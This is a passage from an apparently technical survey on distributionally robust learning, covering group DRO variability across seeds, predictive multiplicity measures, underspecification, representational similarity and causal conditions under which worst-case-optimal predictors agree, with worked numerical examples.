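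The choice of groups also changes the outcome. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports group DRO results on four datasets with the examples divided in different ways. Some divisions raised worst-group accuracy above the baseline, and others lowered it. With randomly assigned groups, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across three seeds ranged from 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points. A seed is a number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples.

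Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, consider a model $h$ with the lowest average risk over the whole population. They prove that for at least one group, if that group is removed from the robust objective, either $h$ minimises the reduced objective or some minimiser of the reduced objective has a higher risk than $h$ on the removed group.

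If there are only two groups and the modeller omits group 1, group DRO minimises the risk on group 2 alone. Unless $h$ already minimises that risk, every robust minimiser has a lower risk than $h$ on group 2. It must then have a higher risk than $h$ on group 1, because $h$ has the lowest average risk.

Both consequences can hold together. In the three-group example with equal group sizes, the model with the lowest average risk is (0, 0), which has a risk of 1 on group C. Without C, (0, 0) is still one of the tied models, whose risks on C range from 0 to 16. The proposition proves that a harmful minimiser exists in some cases, but it does not show that training returns it. Gourabathina and colleagues use the proposition to motivate a method that corrects a trained model without group labels, by adjusting its output along a few directions in which its errors concentrate.

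Few of these studies directly measure how much the worst-group result varies between runs. The standard deviations that Sagawa and colleagues report are binomial, so they reflect the number of test examples, not variation between training runs. *CTC-DRO* (2025), which adapts group DRO to speech recognition in several languages, compares results over four seeds. The comparison covers two pretrained speech models, MMS and XLS-R, and two sets of languages, chosen because they had shown the smallest gains in single runs. It measures error as the percentage of characters wrong in the worst language.

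| Language set and model | Baseline, mean ± standard deviation | CTC-DRO, mean ± standard deviation | Seeds on which CTC-DRO did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, MMS | 58.7 ± 2.1 | 56.6 ± 1.1 | 3 of 4 |
| Set 1, XLS-R | 76.4 ± 15.0 | 58.6 ± 2.5 | 4 of 4 |
| Set 3, MMS | 32.0 ± 1.6 | 31.3 ± 0.7 | 2 of 4 |
| Set 3, XLS-R | 33.2 ± 1.0 | 34.7 ± 2.2 | 2 of 4 |

Robust training gave XLS-R a large gain on set 1 and made its results much less variable. On set 3, the differences are similar in size to the variation between seeds, and XLS-R did slightly worse on average with robust training.

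Seeds can affect other properties much more than they affect accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports how often a classifier's answer is mathematically guaranteed not to change when the input changes slightly. Across ten seeds, this rate had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a range of 83%. Picard (2021) found a standard deviation of only 0.1% in the accuracy of ResNet50 models trained on the ImageNet photographs with 50 seeds. The contrast raises the possibility that networks with nearly equal accuracy differ in what they have learned, though these experiments do not measure worst-group accuracy.

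## Do equally scoring models learn the same thing?

Two models with the same worst-case risk may give different answers, rely on different features or represent their inputs differently. Most published comparisons match models on average accuracy, so they provide only indirect evidence about models with the same worst-case risk.

### Disagreement in answers

Suppose a model class contains only three binary classifiers, J, K and L, and the modeller evaluates them on ten inputs. Inputs 1 to 5 come from one group and inputs 6 to 10 from another.

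| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| J | − | − | + | − | + | + | + | − | + | − |
| K | + | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | + | − |
| L | + | − | − | − | + | − | − | − | + | − |

Each classifier makes one mistake in each group, so all three have a 20% error rate on both groups and therefore the same worst-case risk and risk profile. But J is wrong on inputs 1 and 6, K on 2 and 6, and L on 3 and 7.

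Conflicting answers from models that perform about equally well are an instance of *predictive multiplicity*. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures of it. Both start from a baseline model $h_0$, the one the modeller would deploy, and a set $S$ of models whose error is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the baseline's. *Ambiguity* is the share of inputs on which at least one model in $S$ contradicts the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of answers that could change if a single model from $S$ replaced the baseline:

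$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)].$$

With J as the baseline, K or L gives a different answer on inputs 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, so ambiguity is 50%. Replacing J with K changes two answers and replacing it with L changes four, so discrepancy is 40%. If the inputs were loan applicants, the outcome for half of them would depend on the choice of model.

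Two binary classifiers disagree on an input only when exactly one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement is therefore the sum of their error rates minus twice the rate at which both are wrong. It follows, as Marx and colleagues prove, that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus $\varepsilon$. J and L reach the limit of 40% because they are never wrong on the same input.

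The same reasoning applies to each distribution in an uncertainty set, so two classifiers that share the lowest worst-case error $v^*$ can disagree on at most a fraction $2v^*$ of the inputs from any distribution in the set. Average error does not limit disagreement within small groups in this way. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of all cases could disagree about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population. Neither bound applies to distributions outside the set.

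Marx and colleagues' paper gives a simple example of severe conflict between equally accurate models. It places 25 points at each corner of a square, with positive labels at two opposite corners and negative labels at the other two. A linear classifier can get at most three corners right. There are four ways to do that, and any two of these classifiers disagree on 50 of the 100 points. The four classifiers together give conflicting predictions for every point, so ambiguity is 100% even with zero tolerance.

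Marx and colleagues also measured multiplicity on the COMPAS dataset, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended. A linear classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of individuals, and 44% of individuals had a prediction that depended on the choice of model. These figures come from integer programming, which searches the whole set of near-minimisers. Retraining with different seeds only samples that set and can miss the models whose predictions differ most.

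Ambiguity and discrepancy count labels, so a tiny change in score can register as a full conflict. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, propose a measure that uses the scores themselves. For one input $x$, each near-minimiser $h$ gives a probability distribution $h(x)$ over the classes. The measure finds the compromise distribution $q$ that is closest on average to these outputs, and chooses the weights $P$ on the models so that the average divergence from $q$ is as large as possible:

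$$\text{Rashomon capacity}(x) = 2^{C(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \sup_{P} \, \inf_{q} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h(x) \,\|\, q),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits. The capacity is 1 if all the models give identical scores. It equals the number of classes if, for every class, some model is certain of it.

| Probability of the positive class from two models | Labels at a threshold of 0.5 | Rashomon capacity |
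|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | Different | 1.0002 |
| 0.60 and 0.90 | Same | 1.07 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | Different | 1.44 |
| 0 and 1 | Different | 2 |

The first pair disagrees about the label even though the two scores are close. In the second pair, both models give the same label, but one is much more confident. The more useful measure depends on whether people act on the label or the score.

### How much do similar models disagree in practice?

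A large set of good models can produce little disagreement. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they searched for simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between demographic groups. The models had different coefficients, but their predictions agreed considerably more than worst-case theory guarantees.

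Such guarantees are weak. Let $p(x)$ be the share of models that are wrong on input $x$. Two models drawn at random, with replacement, disagree there with probability $2p(x)(1 - p(x))$. This is concave in $p$, so its average over all inputs is at most $2e(1-e)$, where $e$ is the average error rate. If the error rate is 30%, the two models are guaranteed to agree on only 58% of inputs on average. Real models usually agree more often because they tend to be wrong about the same people. Singh and Castillo also restricted the model class, requiring small integer coefficients and forbidding adverse indicators from lowering the predicted risk, which may have contributed to the agreement.

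Calibration, which adjusts a trained model's scores to match observed frequencies, can also change how much models disagree. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) examined this effect on nine credit-risk datasets. Calibration reduced disagreement when the models' scores were systematically off. When the scores were already accurate, it could increase both disagreement and calibration error, because the adjustment fitted noise in a small held-out sample. Applicants in the minority class received conflicting predictions more often than others.

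The size of these effects depends partly on what counts as an equally good model. Cavus kept every model whose AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was within 5% of the best. On the dataset where the best model reached 0.995, this rule would include a model with an AUC of 0.945. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in the models' quality.

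Models can also agree on a wrong answer, as J and K do on input 6. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) raises this problem for systems that send unstable predictions to a human reviewer, and tests its method on fine-tuned language models. A reviewer who sees only the cases where models disagree will miss the mistakes they all share.

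### Tests that separate two features

The earlier example compared a bird classifier that uses only shape with one that uses only the background. A classifier can also combine the two features. Let $s$ be +1 if the bird has the shape of a waterbird and −1 otherwise, and let $b$ be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. Consider classifiers that predict the sign of

$$f_\alpha = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha) b, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

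When $s = b$, the score is $s$ for every $\alpha$, so all the classifiers give the same answer. For a waterbird on land, where $s = 1$ and $b = -1$, the score is $2\alpha - 1$, so a classifier answers correctly if $\alpha$ is above ½ and incorrectly if it is below ½.

If the uncertainty set contains only mixtures of birds on their usual backgrounds, a classifier that relies on the background can tie with classifiers that rely on the shape of the beak or feet. Adding waterbirds on land as a separate group rules out classifiers that rely mainly on the background. But this only breaks ties between features that the groups separate. The remaining classifiers could still rely on either the beak or the feet, provided both predict equally well in every group.

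D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem its usual name in machine learning. They call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, where a predictor scores better on the training data by using the wrong feature. For example, dermatologists had marked suspicious skin lesions with ink, and a classifier trained on their photographs relied heavily on the ink. One would expect repeated training runs to share the defect in a structural conflict, whereas an underspecified pipeline may return a predictor that uses the intended feature in some runs but not others.

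D'Amour and colleagues detect such differences with stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary held-out data do not. A stratified test compares performance across subgroups, and a shifted test measures average performance on a changed distribution, such as blurred photographs. A contrastive test changes one aspect of an individual input and checks whether the output changes as it should. For the bird classifiers, this could mean replacing the water behind a bird with a forest. D'Amour and colleagues trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the seed, and found underspecification in all these applications.

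McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave the clearest early demonstration in language processing, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs that Sagawa and colleagues used in their experiments. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and the runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

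All 100 models had between 83.6% and 84.8% accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs, and they tended to make the same mistakes. Every model was right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on the same 526, and two models agreed on 93.1% of examples on average. If their errors had been independent, two models would have agreed on at most about 73% of examples, because exactly one of them would have been right on the other 27%.

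McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a dataset in which word overlap and grammar can point to different answers. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Performance was fairly consistent in five of the six main categories of HANS, and most of the variation came from the sixth, where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. The models therefore handled grammar very differently even though they agreed closely on ordinary data.

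According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues (2022) later compared the weights of these models and found that those that handled grammar relatively well and those that relied on word overlap had ended training in separate basins of the loss. Two networks share a basin if a path of low loss connects their weights.

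Some of the variation in test error between runs can come from the particular examples in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for the smaller and larger versions of BERT on a paraphrase task. For the smaller version, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but after correcting for the finite test set, the estimated standard deviation of the true error rate was only 0.21 points. The best 15% of its runs on the validation set were 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For the larger version, the corrected standard deviation was 2.08 points, so those runs differed in average risk as well.

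Models with matching accuracy also differ on another stress test, certified robustness. The ten handwritten-digit classifiers described earlier differed by only 0.057 points in accuracy, but their certified rates had a standard deviation of nearly 29 points. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports a smaller effect for ten networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars. The standard deviation was 0.198 points for their accuracy and between 4.9 and 11.8 points for their certified rates, depending on the size of the permitted change to the image.

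On the digits, networks with a high certified rate on one half of the test images also tended to have a high rate on the other half, with correlations above 96%. On the Mars photographs, the correlation was as low as 31%. The differences between the digit networks were therefore consistent across images, but some of the variation on Mars may reflect which 50 images were in each half. The verifier also had a five-minute limit per image, so a low certified rate may mean that a network is hard to verify, not that its answers are unstable.

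All ten networks minimised average loss. Their spread in certified rates suggests that models with equal average risk can have quite different worst-case risks under small changes to the input. Such models would score differently under a robust objective that allowed those changes.

### Comparing internal representations

Swapping hidden units is only one way to change a network's internals without changing its function. Doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it changes nothing in the output if the unit uses the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. More generally, let $R$ be a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit in the last hidden layer, and let $W$ be the weights of the final linear classifier. For any rotation matrix $Q$,

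$$(RQ)(Q^\top W) = RW.$$

A network with the representation $RQ$ and the classifier $Q^\top W$ therefore gives the same outputs as one with $R$ and $W$, but the two networks might have little in common when compared unit by unit.

Measures of representational similarity ignore such differences. The most popular, centred kernel alignment (CKA), first subtracts the mean of each column and then computes

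$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\lVert R'^\top R \rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^\top R \rVert_F \; \lVert R'^\top R' \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If $R' = RQ$, all the norms in the formula are equal and the result is 1. Orthogonal Procrustes looks for the rotation that brings one representation closest to the other and measures the distance that remains. A more local measure, Jaccard similarity, finds each input's nearest neighbours in both representations and computes how far the two sets of neighbours overlap.

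Two models can both score highly and still give different answers. Suppose two networks compress each input to the same number $r$, but one predicts the positive class when $r > 0.4$ and the other when $r > 0.6$. Their representations are identical, but they disagree on every input with $r$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

Several studies have nevertheless found that networks converge internally. Kornblith and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the same architecture trained from two random initialisations should reach highly similar representations. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compares networks by their shared invariances, the changes to an input that leave each network's representation the same. Training on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, substantially increased shared invariances between networks with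 different initialisations, and even between a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and one trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports that adversarial training also made layers more similar across networks trained under different schemes.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broader version of this claim, the platonic representation hypothesis. They found that representations become more alike as models grow or train on more tasks. All these results concern similarity up to some set of transformations, and none directly measures agreement on individual answers.

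A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed view of what a network encodes. It is a small, separate network that learns a dictionary of directions and reconstructs each of the original network's internal activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to interpret each direction as a feature, such as a topic or a grammatical role. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same language models. For autoencoders with 131,000 directions trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

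Both autoencoders described the same language model, so the difference cannot come from the model. The autoencoder's training problem has many near-minimisers. For example, one dictionary might contain directions for waterbirds and landbirds, while another contains directions for birds and water. Both could reconstruct the activations about equally well. In a later reply, Song and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers should explicitly aim for consistency between dictionaries, and reported an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features for one type of autoencoder with suitable design choices.

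A researcher comparing two tied models with this tool would therefore need several autoencoders for each model. The comparison would give evidence of a difference between the models only if dictionaries from different models differed more than dictionaries from the same model.

### Networks trained against a worst case

No published study seems to have matched networks on measured worst-case or worst-group risk and then compared their answers, features and representations. The closest evidence comes from adversarial training, which alters each training example by the change of size at most $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the altered example. This is a distributionally robust problem whose uncertainty set contains every distribution obtained by moving each training example by at most $\epsilon$.

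Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that adversarially robust networks trained for the same task learn similar representations whatever their architecture or initialisation. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested this on more datasets and with more measures in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025). They compared pairs of image classifiers in which both networks were trained on the same data with the same $\epsilon$. The two networks could still have different worst-case risks, because $\epsilon$ sets the training problem but does not determine how well each network solves it.

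| Comparison as $\epsilon$ increases | ImageNet1k | ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Representations of ordinary images | More similar | No consistent trend; only Jaccard similarity correlated significantly |
| Representations of inverted images | More similar | More similar |

The networks' answers on ordinary images agreed less on average as robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues also used inverted images, shown in the second row of the table, to test which features a network uses. They altered an image until one network represented it almost the same way as a target image from another class. This mainly adds features that the network relies on, so a second network that relied on other features would not represent the altered image like the target. As robustness increased, the networks' representations of these images became more similar, which suggests that robust networks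 used more of the same features. Their answers on these images also became more alike.

Agreement on ordinary images may have fallen simply because robust networks are usually less accurate on them, and more errors leave more room for disagreement. But agreement was well below the maximum possible given the small differences in accuracy within pairs.

Klabunde and colleagues then looked for the source of the disagreement. For pairs of the most robust ImageNet1k networks, they measured how similar the two networks' representations were, separately for images on which the networks agreed and disagreed. By three of the four measures, the representations were slightly *more* similar on the images where the networks disagreed, so different representations were an unlikely explanation. They then removed each network's final classifier and trained a new linear one on the existing representation.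 The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals but agreed with each other more, except in pairs that involved a small network whose new classifier performed poorly. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise in the final layer, even when the layers below encode similar information.

A single similarity score can hide this kind of difference. A few data points can dominate CKA, and researchers have found its scores fragile. But the other measures gave similar trends on each dataset, so the choice of measure does not explain why ImageNet1k differed from the others.

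### Group constraints and arbitrary answers

*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows that group-fairness constraints can increase disagreement between equally scoring models, even though they can exclude some of the tied models. One of its examples uses classifiers that answer yes when a single number exceeds a threshold. Without a constraint, only one threshold has the lowest error. That threshold violates a limit on the difference in error rates between two groups, and two different thresholds tie for the lowest error among those that satisfy the limit.

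Long and colleagues also trained baseline classifiers with different seeds and applied existing fairness methods to them. When predicting students' performance, the random forests mostly agreed before correction. After one fairness correction, the predictions were consistent across seeds for about half the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin toss.

On data from Brazilian college entrance exams, fairness corrections reduced the average gap in true-positive and false-positive rates between groups from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell from 67% to 66%. Two methods made scores more consistent across random seeds for the half of individuals whose scores varied least, but much less consistent for the other half. A third method produced models that agreed on 90% of individuals, so imposing a fairness constraint does not necessarily make scores less consistent.

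Differential privacy, which adds randomness to training to limit what a model reveals about any one person, raises a similar problem. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) reports that models with similar accuracy can differ in how often they disagree. In a dataset on contraception, the randomness of training affected predictions for patients aged 16 to 30 more than for those aged 30 to 40.

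Fairness constraints and worst-group objectives differ because a model can equalise error rates by doing worse on the easier group, as the zero-sensitivity model did. But one theorem by Long and colleagues applies to both. They construct $m$ classifiers that each have the same error rate $\varepsilon$ in every group, for any dataset whose groups are not too small and with no restriction on the model class. The classifiers make mistakes on different examples, so ambiguity can reach $m\varepsilon$, up to a maximum of 100%.

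The classifiers in this construction have identical risk profiles, and therefore equal worst-group error. With ten classifiers and a 10% error rate, every individual can be misclassified by one of them, although any two classifiers disagree on at most 20% of individuals. If some model could classify everyone correctly, these classifiers would be only near-minimisers, with worst-group error 10 percentage points above the minimum. The theorem proves that such a set exists, but does not show that training would return its members.

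## Does a larger uncertainty set make the solutions agree?

A modeller might add distributions to the uncertainty set to separate tied models. This can remove solutions, but it can also introduce new ones.

Let $R$ be the worst-case risk over the original set and $R'$ the worst-case risk over a larger set that contains it. Adding distributions cannot lower the maximum, so $R'(\theta) \ge R(\theta)$ for every model. Suppose the lowest attainable value, $v^*$, is the same for both sets. Any $\theta$ that minimises $R'$ then satisfies $R(\theta) \le R'(\theta) = v^*$, so it was already a solution. The larger set can therefore only remove solutions. But if the lowest value rises to $v'$, a minimiser of $R'$ can have $R(\theta)$ as high as $v'$, so models that were not optimal for the original set may become optimal.

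### Shrinking and growing solution sets

The value stays the same if one model attains the lowest possible risk on every distribution and that lowest risk is the same number $c$ each time. No model can get below $c$ anywhere, so a model's worst-case risk equals $c$ only if its risk is exactly $c$ on every distribution. The solution set is therefore the intersection of the separate minimiser sets:

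$$\Theta^* = \bigcap_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

Adding a distribution of this kind either shrinks the intersection or leaves it unchanged. For example, if the training data contain no noise and some model in the class fits every group, the lowest risk on each group is zero, and adding a new group removes the models that make errors on that group.

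However, the groups' lowest risks must be equal. In the earlier example with only groups A and B, the model (0, 1) is best on both groups, but the noise in A still allows every $\theta_2$ from −1 to 3.

The three-group example shows both effects if the modeller adds the groups one at a time. The last row of the table adds a group D, with input (0, 1) and target 3.

| Groups in the set | Lowest worst-case risk | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
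|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | anything | 1 |
| B, C | 1 | anything | 0 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 |
| A, B, C, D | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Adding C changes the prediction at (0, 1), but the solutions still agree on it. Adding the noisy group A makes the solutions agree at (1, 0) but lets them differ at (0, 1), because models may now have a risk of up to 4 on B and C. Adding D leaves the optimal value at 4, so it can only remove solutions, and it removes all but one. The number of distributions in the set is therefore a poor guide to how far the solutions agree.

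### What low regret under many shifts requires

Noise creates slack because the objective compares raw losses. *Regret* is the gap between a model's performance on a distribution and the best attainable performance on it, so unavoidable noise does not count towards it. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

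Their environment is a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, which earns a utility $U$. A shift $\sigma$ changes the environment, and the agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Its policy $\pi_\sigma$ must come within $\delta$ of the optimal policy $\pi^*_\sigma$ for that shift:

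$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta.$$

This must hold for every mixture of *local interventions*. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 2 to it. The shifts must cover every variable in the environment, including those the agent cannot observe.

The proof recovers the network from the points at which the agent changes its decision. In a simple case, the agent guesses a binary variable $Y$ and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. A researcher wants to know the probability $p$ that $Y = 1$ after an intervention sets another variable, $X$, to 1. The researcher applies this intervention with probability $q$ and otherwise sets $Y$ to 0. The agent knows $q$ but not which intervention was applied. Since $Y$ equals 1 with probability $qp$, an optimal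 agent switches its guess from 0 to 1 when $q$ passes $1/(2p)$. If the agent switches at $q = 0.625$, then $p = 0.8$. (If $p$ is below ½, the researcher sets $Y$ to 1 instead of 0 in the other intervention.) Repeating the procedure with $X$ set to 0 shows whether $X$ affects $Y$.

An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch slightly too early or too late, so a switch at 0.625 shows only that $p$ lies between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that, for almost all decision problems of this type, optimal policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence utility. With small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

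A low maximum loss requires much less. In the guessing problem, as in the earlier example of a coin with unknown bias, an agent can minimise its maximum loss by guessing at random, without learning anything about $X$ or $Y$. But its regret is high. When an intervention fixes $Y$ at 1, an informed agent is always right, so the random guesser's regret is ½.

Two agents with zero regret under all these shifts must encode the same causal model, and they make the same decision unless several are equally good. This is strong agreement in the information their policies contain, but the theorem does not show that their internal representations are alike.

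The theorem also requires robustness to a far wider range of shifts than changes in a few group proportions. Exceptions to it include finely tuned environments in which a variable changes only the spread of the outcome and never the expected utility. The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine utility. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend beyond this case, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

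The theorem also does not show that training produces such agents. Data from a single distribution often fit both "X causes Y" and "Y causes X". If the right decision after a shift depends on which is true, no algorithm using only those data can guarantee low regret.

### When the causal predictor is worst-case optimal

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, study the ordinary worst-case objective with squared loss. In their model $Y = f(X) + \xi$, where $f$ is the *causal function* and $\xi$ is noise with mean zero. The model allows confounding, in which a hidden variable influences both $X$ and $\xi$, so that $X$ carries information about the noise. Interventions change how $X$ arises but do not change $f$ or the distribution of $\xi$, so the causal function has the same risk, $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$, under all of them.

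Some interventions make $X$ independent of the hidden variable, for instance by setting $X$ at random. The risk of any predictor $g$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[(f(X) - g(X))^2] + \mathrm{Var}(\xi),$$

which is never below $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$. One such intervention in the set is therefore enough to make the causal function a worst-case minimiser. The distribution it produces is least favourable, so any other minimiser must agree with $f$ on its inputs but may differ elsewhere. Further interventions of this kind leave the lowest worst-case risk at $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$, so they can only remove solutions.

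For linear predictors, Christiansen and colleagues prove that the causal function is the *only* minimiser if the interventions can make $X$ vary without limit in every direction. A one-variable example shows what happens when the shifts are bounded. Let $X = H + a$ and $Y = X + H + \varepsilon$, where the hidden variable $H$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The shift $a$ is independent of both, and its mean square is at most $s$. The causal slope is 1. A predictor $bX$ has worst-case risk

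$$(1 - b)^2(1 + s) + 2(1 - b) + 2,$$

which is lowest at $b = 1 + 1/(1+s)$.

| Bound on the shift, $s$ | Worst-case optimal slope | Its worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of the causal slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| no limit | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each row has a single solution, and enlarging the set moves that solution from the ordinary least-squares slope towards the causal one rather than selecting among several solutions. For bounded shifts, the causal slope is never optimal because it does not use the information $X$ contains about $H$.

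The extra accuracy depends on choosing the right set. If a modeller assumes $s = 1$ but the actual shift has a mean square of 9, the slope of 1.5 has a risk of 3.5, compared with 2 for the causal slope. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a worst-case minimiser does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case if all the real shifts lie inside the assumed set, but it can do worse if some lie outside. They also show that, under any intervention in the set, the root-mean-square distance between the causal function and a worst-case minimiser is at most twice the standard deviation of $\xi$. Two tied minimisers can therefore be at most four standard deviations apart.

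Another approach looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* that adding environments cannot enlarge the set of such features. A new environment leaves the set unchanged if it preserves those relations.

Their example is a classifier for photographs of cats and dogs, each with a background and a photographer's signature. In both training environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. In one environment, Irma took most of the cat photographs and Eric most of the dog photographs, and in the other it was the reverse. The environments therefore rule out the signature as a way to tell cats from dogs, but not the background. But each environment mixes two sources, and in the smaller source the cats are on grass and the dogs in water. Splitting the same data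 into four environments rules out the background as well, so which features the environments rule out depends on how the modeller divides the data.

### Shifts in directions absent from training

These results assume that the modeller can calculate the worst-case risk. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, examine what happens when the training data fit several causal models, each with its own worst-case risk. They use a linear model with several covariates:

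$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^{*\top} X_e + \xi.$$

The shift $A_e$ varies between environments $e$ and is independent of the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$, which may be correlated with each other. The data determine the causal coefficients $\beta^*$ only along the directions in which the training environments shift. The data still determine the worst-case risk if the test shifts stay within those directions, but not if the test shifts include new ones.

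Kostin and colleagues therefore take a second maximum, over every causal model that fits the training data and whose coefficients are no longer than a known bound. The resulting risk of a predictor $\beta$ is

$$\gamma'\left(L + \lVert N^\top \beta \rVert\right)^2 + \gamma\,(\beta_{S} - \beta)^\top M (\beta_{S} - \beta) + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2].$$

Here the columns of $N$ are the new directions, and $\gamma'$ is the strength of the shifts in them. $L$ is the greatest possible length of the undetermined part of $\beta^*$. The middle term covers the familiar directions, where $\beta_{S}$ is the part of $\beta^*$ that the data determine, $M$ describes the shifts and $\gamma$ is their strength. The last term is the risk on unshifted data, $P_0$.

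Every predictor has a risk of at least $\gamma' L^2$ plus the lowest worst-case risk for the familiar shifts alone. The lowest achievable risk therefore keeps growing as the new shifts become stronger. Above a certain strength, the best predictor gives no weight to the new directions.

Suppose the modeller in the one-variable example has only unshifted data, for which the least-squares slope is 2, and knows only that the causal slope lies between −4 and 4. The risk of a slope $b$ is then $\gamma'(4 + |b|)^2 + (2 - b)^2 + 1$. The best slope is 2 when $\gamma' = 0$, 0.8 when $\gamma' = 0.25$, and 0 whenever $\gamma' \geq 0.5$.

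For each $\gamma'$ there is exactly one solution, so all modellers who solve this problem exactly will agree. But the causal slope is 1, and when they agree on a slope of 0, they have all chosen to ignore $X$ because they cannot determine its effect from the data. A unique solution under a larger uncertainty set can therefore reflect caution rather than knowledge of the causal slope.

Kostin and colleagues compared their predictor with ordinary least squares and with anchor regression, which protects against shifts in directions present in the training data. On simulated data, anchor regression's error levelled off as these shifts grew stronger, while that of least squares kept rising. When shifts occurred in new directions, all three errors rose, but their predictor's rose much more slowly than the other two and stayed close to the theoretical minimum.

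They also used measurements of gene activity in single cells, predicting the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. They trained on undisturbed cells and on cells with one of those three genes experimentally switched off, then varied the share of test cells with a different gene switched off. Anchor regression and a related method did best when that share was zero. At higher shares, both did worse than least squares, and the new predictor's lead over them grew with the share. The experiment covers only small linear prediction problems, but it supports the point that protection against familiar shifts may not carry over to new ones.

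### Building meaning into the uncertainty set

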